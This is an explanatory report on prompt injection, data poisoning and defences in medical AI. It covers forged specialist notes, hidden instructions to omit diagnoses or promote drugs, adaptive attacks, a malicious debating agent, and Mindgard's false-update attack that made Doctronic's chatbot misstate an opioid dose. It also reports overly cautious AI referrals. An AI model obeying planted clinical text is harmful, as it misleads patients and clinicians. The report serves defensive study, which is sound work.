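*N* is the number of attacked cases. The term in brackets is 1 for an answer graded *k* or higher and 0 otherwise. The threshold *k* is 2 for attack success and 3 for severe harm, so the two rates differ by the share of answers graded exactly 2. These answers could mislead someone but are only moderately harmful.

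A defence can therefore make harmful answers less severe without making them less common. The published rates for Meditron-70B on the 64 document attacks correspond to these counts:

| Severity of answer | No defence | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|
| Severe (3 or 4) | 34 | 24 |
| Moderate (2) | 18 | 27 |
| Mild or none (0 or 1) | 12 | 13 |

CHER fell by nearly 16 percentage points, but the attack success rate fell only from 81.2% to 79.7%. An operator would conclude from attack success alone that the defence did almost nothing, but would miss the 27 answers that could still mislead a patient by looking only at CHER.

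The rates of severe harm and attack success can move in opposite directions. With the context sanitizer, severe harm from document attacks on MedGemma-4B fell from 21.9% to 18.8%, while attack success rose from 64.1% to 65.6%.

### How far to trust the benchmark's numbers

The rates come from small samples, because the researchers tested the models on only a tenth of the items, including 67 direct attacks and 64 document attacks. The guard's 15-point improvement for Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, reflects a drop from 44 harmful answers to 34. Some differences may also be unrelated to stopping attacks. In the document attacks, the user's message contains no attack for the input guard to remove, yet Meditron-7B's rate of severe harm fell from 54.7% to 42.2% with the guard on.

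The grades are a bigger problem. The judge was Qwen-2.5-72B, which also helped to build the benchmark and was one of the models tested. It returned unreadable grades for 27% of the attacked answers, and the main results count all of these as harmful. For Meditron-7B under direct attack, the published rates imply that 59 of 67 grades were unreadable. Its CHER of 98.5% therefore consists mostly of unreadable grades, and counting those as harmless would lower it to 10.4%.

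The same change would lower Qwen-2.5-72B's undefended rate from 65.7% to 50.7%, a drop as large as the improvement credited to the guard. The breakdown covers only undefended models, so some of that improvement could come from the judge returning more readable grades.

Other judges gave very different ratings of harm. Among the readable grades, Qwen-2.5-72B rated about 60% of its own undefended answers to direct attacks as severely harmful, while Qwen-2.5-32B and Mixtral-8x7B rated none of those answers as severely harmful. There is some support for the main judge, because the researchers chose it from three candidates after comparing the candidates' grades with experts' labels. Two physicians also graded 300 answers and agreed with each other 97.3% of the time on whether harm was severe, but this check did not measure their agreement with the judge.

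The ranking of the 13 models also depended on the judge. Llama-3.1-70B's ranking was similar to the main judge's, but Qwen-2.5-32B's matched it only loosely on document attacks, and Mixtral-8x7B's was closer to the reverse on direct attacks. Lee and colleagues advise treating the absolute rates as estimates.

Most of the tested models are also old. In July 2026 the researchers added a small check of newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a defence, 62.7% of GPT-5.5's answers to direct attacks were severely harmful, as were 70.1% of Gemini's. The input guard reduced both to 50.7%. Neither model gave a severely harmful answer to a document attack, but both refused about 80% of those questions. At least 14 of GPT-5.5's 64 answers counted both as refusals and as moderately harmful or worse. Either a refusal can still mislead the reader, or the judge misgraded some of them.

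It is hard to tell whether direct attacks in messages or attacks in documents are more dangerous, because they mostly concern different topics. About 93% of the direct attacks concern emergencies, where bad advice can easily be fatal, while about 94% of the document attacks concern guidelines and research evidence. Part of the difference in severity probably comes from the questions rather than the route.

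Every document attack in the benchmark starts with a poisoned document already among the model's sources, so the rates don't account for how likely a search is to return one. Lee and colleagues tested this separately, and three search methods consistently ranked the poisoned documents in the top three. But each search covered only ten documents, and a hospital's collection may hold thousands.

### Developers' own injection tests

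Developers of the largest models now test resistance to prompt injection before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attacks in internal tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. It also resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and uses the same approach to generate the tests, so these results may overstate how well the model resists unfamiliar attacks.

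Results were worse in an outside test by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks on agents that were writing code, using tools or operating a computer. When the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one succeeded was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a hospital, someone who alters a single guideline effectively gets another attempt each time a doctor asks a question that retrieves it.

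In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest attack success rate yet recorded on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In Anthropic's wider tests of attacks on agents, Mythos 5 performed about as well as the company's other recent models. An operator needs results for the exact version it uses. For models released in November, these are covered in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

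Published defences generally fail much more often against new attacks designed to get around them. Tests may also leave out attacks that matter to a clinical operator. Gray Swan's attacks on GPT-6 Astra, for example, tried to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money. An agent that resisted all of them could still treat a forged letter from an obstetrician as genuine.

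## Separate checks on clinical claims and on the model's internal state

A letter forged to look like an obstetrician's can get past a filter that searches for commands, because the letter contains none. A filter that treated every recommendation as an attack would delete much of the medical record.

Sakib and colleagues measured this weakness on MDAgents, a system in which several models can discuss a case. They took 591 questions from a US medical licensing exam and added to each case a passage promoting a wrong answer. Some passages were commands to give that answer, while others presented it as a clinical opinion or a research result. The table shows, as percentages, how often the attack turned a correct answer into the attacker's choice when MDAgents ran on Llama-3.3-70B.

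| Planted passage | No defence | PromptGuard 2 | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to give the answer | 99.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Instruction to play a role | 97.1 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Invented published study | 74.6 | 74.6 | 54.9 |
| Consensus of a specialist team | 53.4 | 53.4 | 43.5 |
| Alert from a decision-support system | 34.7 | 34.7 | 21.4 |
| Opinion of a self-described specialist | 35.8 | 35.8 | 1.2 |

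PromptGuard 2 had no effect on the persuasive passages. It stopped every command, but the system then gave no answer. PromptArmor caught nearly all the opinions from a self-described specialist but missed most of the other persuasive text. It flagged none of the misleading texts from MedMisBench or MPIB.

Three other checks can be run without finding a command. One compares claims with a store of medical facts, another compares clinical judgments with the patient's findings, and the third looks for signs of interference in the model's internal activity.

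### Comparing claims with a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets, each made of two concepts and the relationship between them, such as "metformin, may treat, type 2 diabetes". In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues used a knowledge graph to screen what models write. They were studying data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false text in a model's training data.

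For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a team led by Eric Oermann of NYU Langone trained its own small models on partly false text. This simulated an attack that NYU Langone describes, in which someone hides fake articles in the invisible code of web pages, where programs that gather training data might collect them. According to the paper's supplement, the team had GPT-3.5 write 50,000 false medical articles for less than $100.

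Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with false text made a model with 4 billion parameters significantly more likely to write harmful statements. The false text was about a million of about 105 billion tokens, or 1,700 articles, and cost less than $4 to write. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a hospital could not detect the problem from those scores.

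The team tried three ordinary remedies: a prompt asking for evidence-based answers, retrieval from 23 million PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning on medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful output. But these models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a prompt or retrieved text might help a modern chatbot more.

The graph check works on the finished answer, which GPT-4 first breaks into triplets. A smaller model then matches each triplet to the closest concepts and relationship in the graph. If the graph does not contain that combination, the software treats the claim as false. An algorithm built the graph, called BIOS, by extracting facts from PubMed, and the version used here had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets.

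Negative statements need special handling because the graph mostly records positive links. The matching step tends to confuse "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" with "aspirin may treat hemorrhagic stroke". The second claim is false and absent from the graph, so the software would wrongly reject the first. The researchers therefore added a program that detects the "not" and reverses the verdict.

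The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. For single claims, the figures were 81.3% and 79.7%.

Together with the published accuracy of 78.1%, these figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check also flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. Suppose a clinic's assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are harmful. At these rates, the check would flag 9 of the 10 and about 560 of the 990 harmless ones, so nearly all its flags would be false alarms. A better model than the small ones in the study might cause fewer false alarms, but a clinic would need to measure that before using the check.

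Most of the errors probably come from extracting the claims and from gaps in the graph. When the researchers tested triplets taken directly from the graph and scrambled versions of them, the software classified more than 99% correctly. They also tried the Unified Medical Language System, a US government resource that links medical vocabularies, but it contained only about 11% of the true relationships they tested. For example, it had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it.

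A larger graph would still not cover everything. The relationships in BIOS, such as "may treat" and "may cause", don't include doses or a patient's kidney function. The graph can confirm that metformin treats diabetes but cannot detect that 3,000 mg is too much for a patient with an eGFR of 38. It also cannot detect that a summary omits a cancer, because there is no false claim to look up. A fake paper might also corrupt a graph built automatically from published research. Yang, Xu and colleagues investigate this possibility in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*.

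*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking answers against biomedical knowledge bases as one of several safeguards. It adds that prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for systems that retrieve documents. The graph check could in principle help with both, since it examines the answer wherever a falsehood came from. But Alber and colleagues tested it on models with poisoned training data, and it may perform differently on answers based on a planted note.

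### Why discussion among models is a weak check

Some medical systems have several models discuss a case, in the hope that they will correct one another. MDAgents rates how complex a case is and assigns it to one model or to a team. MedAgents always uses a group of models that act as specialists and revise a joint report until they agree. Sakib and colleagues compared both systems with single models, using eight kinds of planted passage, two of which were commands. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. The last column shows the rates for the researchers' own defence, which checks clinical judgments against the patient's findings.

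| System | No defence | PromptArmor | Findings check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen model | 28.7 | 14.3 | 4.1 |
| MDAgents with Qwen | 26.8 | 15.0 | 3.7 |
| MedAgents with Qwen | 21.7 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Single Llama model | 52.2 | 17.7 | 5.6 |
| MDAgents with Llama | 60.9 | 23.9 | 7.4 |

Discussion helped somewhat in MedAgents, but MDAgents with Llama was easier to mislead than Llama alone. A group can outvote a mistaken member only if the others disagree, and here every member read the same planted passage. Most members of a Llama team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without an attack and in almost two-thirds with one. Under attack, the wrong answer they agreed on was almost always the attacker's.

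An attacker might instead control one agent in the group. In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) replaced one of five GPT-4o agents with a malicious one that invented citations and evidence. A judge model scored how safe the opening of each response was. The score fell by 2.6% in a decentralised group and by 8.7% in a group that shared all its messages in a common pool. In a group with a leader, it fell by 6.0% after one round of debate and by 17.2% after three, so longer discussion gave the malicious agent more influence.

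The defence gave every agent a questionnaire based on tests for manipulative and psychopathic personalities, then isolated agents that both scored badly and behaved dangerously. This restored most of the lost safety. It would probably not help against a planted note, because every agent could be honest and still treat the note as true.

*Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied bad advice given during a simulated consultation. Across 50 cases, a wrong hint lowered the accuracy of the model playing the doctor only from 50% to 48%. In 25 cases where the model's diagnosis had been unstable throughout, a wrong hint while it was questioning the patient lowered accuracy from 60% to 32%. The samples are small, but they suggest that a multi-agent system is easiest to mislead when its diagnosis is already unstable.

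### Checking judgments against the patient's findings

Sakib and colleagues' defence starts after the system has given its first answer. In their example, MDAgents has to advise on a newborn exposed to HIV. The record includes a correct judgment that a detectable viral load puts the baby at high risk, but also a planted note that cites expert consensus in favour of reassurance. MDAgents recommends reassurance, and the defence then takes four steps.

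1. A small model goes through the sentences one at a time and labels them observations or interpretations, using the SOAP distinction between findings and judgments. Symptoms, examination results and past treatments are observations. Diagnoses, recommendations and general medical claims are interpretations, whoever made them. The planted note is therefore an interpretation.
2. A larger model reads the interpretations and MDAgents' answer, and judges whether any interpretation supports that answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands. Here the planted note supports reassurance, so the process continues.
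3. The larger model judges each interpretation using only the observations and its own medical knowledge. It does not see MDAgents' answer, and its instructions tell it to disregard who made a claim. The judgment about the viral load passes, and the planted note fails.
4. The software deletes the failed note, and MDAgents answers again. It now recommends preventive treatment with zidovudine.

The forged opinion about lisinopril should fail in the same way, because the record shows that the woman is pregnant, and a capable model has learned that the drug is dangerous in pregnancy.

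For MDAgents with Llama, the defence reduced attack success from 60.9% to 7.4%, compared with 23.9% for PromptArmor, the best of the seven existing defences tested. Accuracy without an attack fell only from 81.4% to 81.2%. PromptArmor used the same Qwen model as this defence's checker, so a stronger model does not explain the difference between them.

The defence was less effective than the filters at stopping commands. With MDAgents and Llama, the two kinds of command succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 2.3% under PromptArmor. The six persuasive passages succeeded 3% to 6% of the time. An operator could reasonably run both defences, although Sakib and colleagues report no test of the combination.

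The results were also weaker on MPIB, where the models wrote free-text answers. The share of harmful answers from MDAgents with Qwen fell from 26.5% to 14.1%, and the reduction was similar when a second judge model scored the answers. The attack may not have caused all of the remaining harm, because MPIB also counts answers that would have been harmful without it.

### Why models reject a note they have just followed

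For each record in which a system had followed the planted text, Sakib and colleagues asked the same model to judge that text against the patient's findings. Qwen and Llama rejected it in 84% to 89% of these records. The models therefore usually had the knowledge to see that the text was unsupported. They also had the knowledge to see that requests about Tylenol were illogical when they complied with them.

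This is probably because the note plays a different role in each task. When a model answers the clinical question, it treats the note as part of the evidence, and the claim of expert consensus makes the note more convincing. In the separate check, the model judges the note itself, using only the findings as evidence.

An experiment on 100 exam cases supports this explanation. Without the labelling step, the checking model judged the note against the whole record, including the note itself, and the expert-consensus attack succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases, compared with about 10% under the full defence. An operator who asks a model to check a record for unsupported statements therefore also has to keep the suspicious text out of the evidence.

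### Adaptive attacks, lost advice and cost

Attackers who know about a defence can write text to evade it. Sakib and colleagues designed one attack against each of the labelling, screening and checking steps. One presented a recommendation as a finding. These attacks succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases with the defence and in 19% to 52% without it.

Attacks succeeded more often when the researchers let a model see the system's answer and rewrite the planted text up to five times. At least one attempt succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the defence, and in 54% to 84% without it. An attacker who can only insert a letter into a patient's record may never see the answer, but one with an account on the system could test and revise the text beforehand.

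The defence can also delete good advice. To measure this, the researchers planted true notes that supported the correct answer. On the ordinary exam questions, a true note raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98% without the defence, but only to 93% with it. On the hardest questions in MedMisBench, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it.

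The checking model keeps a note only if it can confirm the note itself. The defence is therefore most likely to delete a specialist's letter when the model doesn't know the answer, which is when the letter is most useful. A checking model with out-of-date knowledge might also reject the current metformin limit. Sakib and colleagues suggest giving the model access to trusted clinical sources. A hospital could also flag judgments that fail the check for a clinician instead of deleting them.

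The defence does not cover false findings. If an attacker removes the pregnancy from the woman's record or changes a laboratory result, the checking model will use the altered record as evidence. Somebody has to verify such facts at their source.

On records without planted text, the defence intervened about 1% of the time and changed 0.2% of correct answers. These records were exam questions, which consist mostly of findings. A real record contains years of assessments and plans, so the defence would probably intervene more often.

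Longer records would also raise the cost, because the labelling model runs separately on every sentence. The exam cases used about 8,000 tokens each, or about $2 per 1,000 cases.

### Translating internal activations into text

As a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information that may not appear in the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into English. Anthropic, where the researchers work, used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

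The method uses two models. A verbalizer reads an activation, written *h*, and produces a short description. A reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers, producing *ĥ*. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average error:

*error* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

If the description omits important information, the reconstructor cannot recover the numbers and the error rises. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The formula does not require the description to be readable or true, so the researchers first train both models on ordinary text summaries.

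Hauke and colleagues used released verbalizers to look for hidden instructions in the medical experiments described earlier. After Gemma-3-27B wrote its answer, the verbalizer described the activation at each of the answer's tokens, and a judge model read the combined descriptions. The judge never saw the discharge letter or image, so the planted text could not directly control it. The same judge separately read the answers. The table gives the number of cases the judge flagged.

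| Attack and form of the hidden text | From the descriptions | From the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omit diagnoses from letters, ordinary language | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Omit diagnoses from letters, control tokens | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Promote a drug in letters, ordinary language | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Promote a drug in letters, control tokens | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Omit diagnoses from images, ordinary language | 18 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
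| Omit diagnoses from images, control tokens | 15 of 19 | 6 of 19 |
| Promote a drug in images, ordinary language | 18 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Promote a drug in images, control tokens | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 |

The answers showed almost no sign of the omission attack. But when the summary left out the kidney cancer, the descriptions included the phrase "affirming positive, reassuring language throughout", which revealed the imposed style.

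The check missed most of the manipulated answers where the attack worked best. With control tokens in the letters, Gemma recommended nifedipine in all 50 answers, and the judge flagged only 7. On Llama-3.3-70B, the judge flagged 49 or 50 of 50 omissions, depending on the form of the hidden text, but only 6 of 50 answers under the drug attack with control tokens, the same number as for unaltered letters.

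False alarms were rare on Gemma, at 1 in 50 unaltered letters for each task, but more common on Llama, at 3 in 50 for the omission task and 6 in 50 for the drug task. At these rates, a hospital that processed 10,000 unaltered letters would get about 200 false alarms with Gemma and 600 to 1,200 with Llama, depending on the task.

The judge's instructions also described the general types of attack in the study, such as false reassurance and product promotion, so the results measure detection of known types. All the attacks gave the model instructions, even when its answer concealed them. Hauke and colleagues did not test forged opinions, which might not leave the trace that instructions do, because the model would simply use them as evidence.

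### Signs of concern before a refusal

Hauke and colleagues also tested Gemma on 20 unsafe medical requests, such as one to fabricate trial data, and 20 ordinary clinical questions. Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with the other six. This time the researchers translated activations from both the request and the answer.

While Gemma was still reading, the descriptions mentioned safety concerns for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused, for the six unsafe requests it carried out, and for none of the ordinary questions. Clear signs of refusal appeared mainly once Gemma began to answer, for all 14 refused requests and none of the six it carried out.

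In these six cases, the model seems to have detected the danger but not acted on it. A monitor could use the early signal to send a request for review before the model answers. But the signal marks a sensitive subject rather than a decision to refuse, and the researchers expect it to flag many harmless medical questions too. A pharmacist's question about a paracetamol overdose might trigger it. The experiment was small and used openly unsafe requests, so it cannot show how well the signal would separate unsafe requests from safe ones in difficult cases.

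### Whether the translation describes the model

A verbalizer is a language model, so it might fill a description with its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this on two earlier translation methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They trained one model on facts about invented people, then asked a verbalizer without those facts to read them from the model's activations. Both methods scored zero on the most unusual set of invented facts.

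They then reversed the arrangement, so that the verbalizer had learned the facts but the model it was supposed to describe had not. The verbalizer still answered correctly 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the type of fact, so it must have supplied those answers from its own training.

This objection is weaker against Hauke and colleagues' main result. Their verbalizer had not seen the letters, and descriptions of unaltered cases rarely led to an alarm, so the difference between altered and unaltered cases must come from the activations. But Li and colleagues also found that activations can preserve much of the input text, so the descriptions might reveal traces of the planted instruction rather than how the model used it.

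Such traces would still help detect an attack, but an operator might find the instruction with less effort by scanning the letter. Hauke and colleagues compared their method only with reading the answer. They cite PIShield, a simple classifier that uses activations directly. In its own tests, it missed 1.4% of injections and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless inputs. However, it returns only a score and needs new training data for a new type of attack.

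A description's details are less reliable than its general theme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contain invented specifics, such as a named king when the text mentions only a dynasty. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a judge model could use descriptions to pick a true account of a conversation from close but false alternatives. On a scale from 0% (the descriptions gave no help) to 100% (a perfect ranking), the judge scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another. It scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

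Denamganaï also proved that a low reconstruction error cannot guarantee a truthful description. Suppose the verbalizer consistently swapped the words "safe" and "dangerous", and the reconstructor swapped them back. The error would not change, but the description would mislead a human reader.

These findings may explain the pattern in the medical results. The omission attack changed the style of the whole answer, and a description of the general theme can reveal that kind of change. The covert drug attack changed little except which ordinary blood pressure drug the model favoured. A clinician could therefore treat an alarm as a reason to reread the letter, but should not rely on a description to identify what the attacker changed.

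*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that developers commonly use the method to audit models before release. It tests extra training as a way to reduce unsupported claims, and translating averages of many activations as a way to process long texts with less computation.

The computation required is a serious obstacle to routine use. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the released verbalizers write about 130 tokens per activation, so checking every token of a 200-token answer would produce about 26,000 tokens of description. As with RISA, a clinic that rents a closed model could not use the method. Nobody has yet tested the medical version against an attacker who knows about it and writes text to evade detection.

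## Limits set outside the model

A model can only produce text. Other software decides whether that text appears on a screen, changes a record or sends a prescription to a pharmacy. An operator can therefore set limits in ordinary code, or require a person's approval, and these still apply when an attacker has misled the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) gives a strict version of this principle, in which untrusted text that an agent has read should not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences.

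Suppose the clinic turns its assistant into an agent that can read the pregnant woman's record, message her pharmacy and prepare prescriptions. The forged obstetrician's letter is still in her record.

### Limits on what the agent can read and change

With read-only access, the agent's software logs in to the record system through an account that can view entries but not add or change them. If planted text causes the model to try to cancel the woman's treatment, the record system rejects the request. The agent can still wrongly tell her that lisinopril is safe, because doing so doesn't change the record. Read-only access also doesn't protect her privacy if the agent can send emails or open web addresses, since planted text could make it send her history to a stranger.

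The clinic can also limit each session to one patient's record. The software identifies the patient when she logs in and adds her patient number to every search itself, so the model cannot retrieve anyone else's record. A planted command to list the clinic's patients with HIV would fail, but one that targeted her own record could still expose it. This limit suits a patient's assistant better than a ward doctor's, because the doctor may want to know which of 20 patients need a kidney test. For the doctor, the software could run a separate session for each patient and collect only a yes or no from each.

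### Lists of permitted drugs and coded checks

A program can compare each drug the model names with a fixed list and discard any request for a drug not on it. If the list omits thalidomide, this check would stop an agent from prescribing it, whatever the agent had read. The check would not stop the agent from prescribing a permitted drug to the wrong patient. Lisinopril, for example, belongs on any list of common blood pressure medicines.

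Coded dose and interaction checks look up the drug in a database and compare its limits with facts about the patient. For the patient with an eGFR of 38, such a check would block 3,000 mg of metformin. But the program has to get the eGFR directly from the laboratory system, because a misled model can put a false number in its summary and the unsafe dose will pass. If the program takes the dose limit from the hospital's mistyped table, it will approve the error it should catch. The check also cannot account for facts that nobody recorded, such as a new pregnancy or a herbal remedy, and a normal dose of the wrong drug may pass every check.

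### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

Some designs divide an agent in two, so that the component with access to tools never reads untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, called CaMeL. A nurse might, for example, ask it to read the latest hospital letter and draft a prescription for any new drug.

1. A planning model sees only the nurse's request and writes a short program: fetch the letter, extract the drug and dose, create a draft.
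2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and fills in the drug and dose.
3. Software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against rules, such as one that requires approval for any dose taken from an outside letter.

A command hidden in a letter cannot add a step to CaMeL's program, because the planning model finishes writing the program before the system opens the letter. In tests covering office work, banking, travel and messaging, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

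A planner without access to letters could miss more useful work in a hospital, where letters often contain legitimate requests, such as to repeat a blood test in two weeks. The hospital could have the reading model copy each request into a form and let a nurse choose which ones to carry out.

False content also passes through this design. If the letter gives a forged dose, the second model will copy it into the draft. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not stop attacks that only change what a summary says, so it would not have prevented the summary that left out a kidney cancer.

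### Approval by a person

Human approval can stop errors that no programmer anticipated, provided that the reviewer recognizes them. The reviewer also needs information that the model could not have altered. An approval screen should show the exact drug, dose and patient from the prescribing software, along with the original test results. If it shows only the model's explanation, planted text that misleads the model can also mislead the reviewer.

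Reviewing a prescription before it goes out can prevent the first injury, while later review can only limit how long the patient takes the wrong drug and prevent the same error in others.

### How Doctronic renews prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic, a New York company, runs a health chatbot for the public and a telehealth service. In January 2026 it began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system renews prescriptions. State law normally reserves renewals for licensed professionals, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement for approved trials. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the pilot's limits.

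The system may renew only drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, such as opioids. The list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, including lisinopril, metformin, antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

To renew a prescription through Doctronic, a patient first proves their identity through an outside service, then uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If Surescripts has a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor, so an altered photograph should not be enough to change a dose. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses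 and overdue laboratory tests, and decides whether renewal is appropriate. The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

Ordinary code can check identity, prescription history and the drug list. To judge whether the drug still suits the patient, the pilot relies on the AI and on what the patient reports. Suppose a man takes 2,000 mg of metformin a day, and his eGFR has fallen to 38 since his last prescription. The drug is on the list, the dose matches Surescripts and no change is requested, but the renewal would give him twice the European maximum for his level of kidney function. The system would need the new test result to stop the renewal. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot.

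The pharmacist may notice things the AI cannot. For example, a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril (Drug Topics, 2026).

### Physician review in the pilot

The agreement has three stages of review. Doctronic's doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

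Other descriptions differ from the signed terms. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says the first stage covers 250 renewals for each drug class, which would make 2,250 renewals in total for the nine permitted classes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check of only 10% of cases.

The pilot was still in its first stage seven months after it began, when Fierce Healthcare reported on it. The published results cover the first five months and are roughly as follows for every 100 requests.

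| What the AI did | What the doctors concluded | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 4 |
| | Neither doctor approved on the information available | 2 |
| Referred to a doctor (28) | Referral was appropriate | 19 |
| | Referral was overly cautious | 9 |

Without prior review, the two renewals that neither doctor approved would have gone to the pharmacy. They may not have been dangerous, since the doctors who hesitated mostly wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. But a rate of 2 in 100 is high enough to justify checking every case at this stage.

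The nine overly cautious referrals resemble over-refusals, although these patients still reached a doctor. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests, but according to TechTarget, the state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

The 91% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers work for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed anything the AI failed to ask about. A second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so this second review could only raise the approval rate. Utah's AI office has started an independent review.

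In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, which they wanted the state to suspend (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). The board's head, Alan Smith, said that patients' conditions have often changed after six months, and that blood thinners become dangerous if someone develops a stomach ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The state has since removed several drugs from the pilot's list, including one for irregular heartbeats, and formed a working group with the board.

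### Mindgard's findings on the public chatbot

In March 2026 the security firm Mindgard published an attack on Doctronic's public chatbot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that the researchers gave the chatbot false regulatory updates. The chatbot then stated that the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin was three times the usual level for most adults, endorsed methamphetamine as a treatment, and repeated a false claim that regulators had suspended COVID-19 vaccines. Mindgard says it reported the problem twice in January and Doctronic's support service closed both reports within days.

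Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, did not dispute that the chatbot could produce unsafe text. "But that text doesn't authorize a prescription," he told MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*. He described the Utah system as structurally different. It takes medicines from the patient's records, checks doses and interactions against outside databases, and cannot renew a drug that is not on the list. The unsafe text appeared in a single session and did not affect other users.

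If the code works as Pavelle describes, he is right about OxyContin. The drug is a controlled substance, so the pilot's software would reject a renewal at any dose. The main advantage of a limit outside the model is that an attacker cannot add a drug to the list of drugs the software will renew by persuading the model.

The reply is less convincing where a doctor makes the final decision. Axios warns that a malicious user could influence medical summaries as well as refill recommendations. A summary for a clinician may take the form of a SOAP note, and a false dose in its plan would look like any other recommendation. A doctor who trusted the note could write a prescription that the AI had no power to issue. Pavelle answers that Doctronic excludes controlled drugs whatever a generated note contains. That exclusion doesn't cover an excessive dose of a drug that isn't controlled, such as a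 blood thinner. He says a doctor reviews every prescription outside Utah, which makes that doctor an important barrier to such an error.

A patient might also get an unsuitable renewal without any technical attack, by not mentioning a bleeding ulcer. A human doctor can be deceived this way too, but one who knows the patient may notice that something is wrong.

### Which claims anyone has tested on the pilot

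| Claim | Evidence | Tested on the pilot system? |
|---|---|---|
| False updates can make the chatbot triple an opioid dose | Mindgard's attack | No, only on the public chatbot |
| The pilot would reject the same attack | The company's description of its design | No |
| The pilot blocks controlled drugs | The company's statements and the state's review | The state reports that the block exists but does not describe an attack on it |
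| Doctors agree with most recommended renewals | Five months of company data | Yes, on patients' requests rather than deliberate attacks |
| Altered text in a note could mislead a reviewing doctor | An argument from how notes are used | No, on neither system |

Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News that his firm could not prove or disprove that a separate version of the chatbot existed. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded in a status update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. However, an attacker is not a typical user, and a doctor was still authorizing every request at that stage, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence of how the software would perform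 alone.

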